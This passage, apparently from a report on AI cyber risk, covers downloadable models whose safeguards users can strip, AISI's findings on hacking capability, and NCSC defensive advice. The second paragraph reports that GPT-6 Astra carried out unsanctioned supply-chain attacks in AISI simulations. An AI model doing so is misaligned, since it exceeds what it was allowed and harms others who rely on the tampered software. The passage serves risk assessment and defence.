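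Whether people can download a model matters just as much. OpenAI can change Astra's filters or close an account, but once a developer lets people download a model, users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall it. AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on hacking tasks, and later found a smaller gap. A government that learns of a dangerous skill in a closed model may therefore have less than a year before anyone can use a similar model without restrictions.

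The danger also depends on what people want to do with a model and what the model does without being asked. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Two models trained with the same amount of compute could differ completely in this respect.

Potential victims can reduce the harm too. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The same models can help defenders find security flaws first, provided defenders get access before attackers do.
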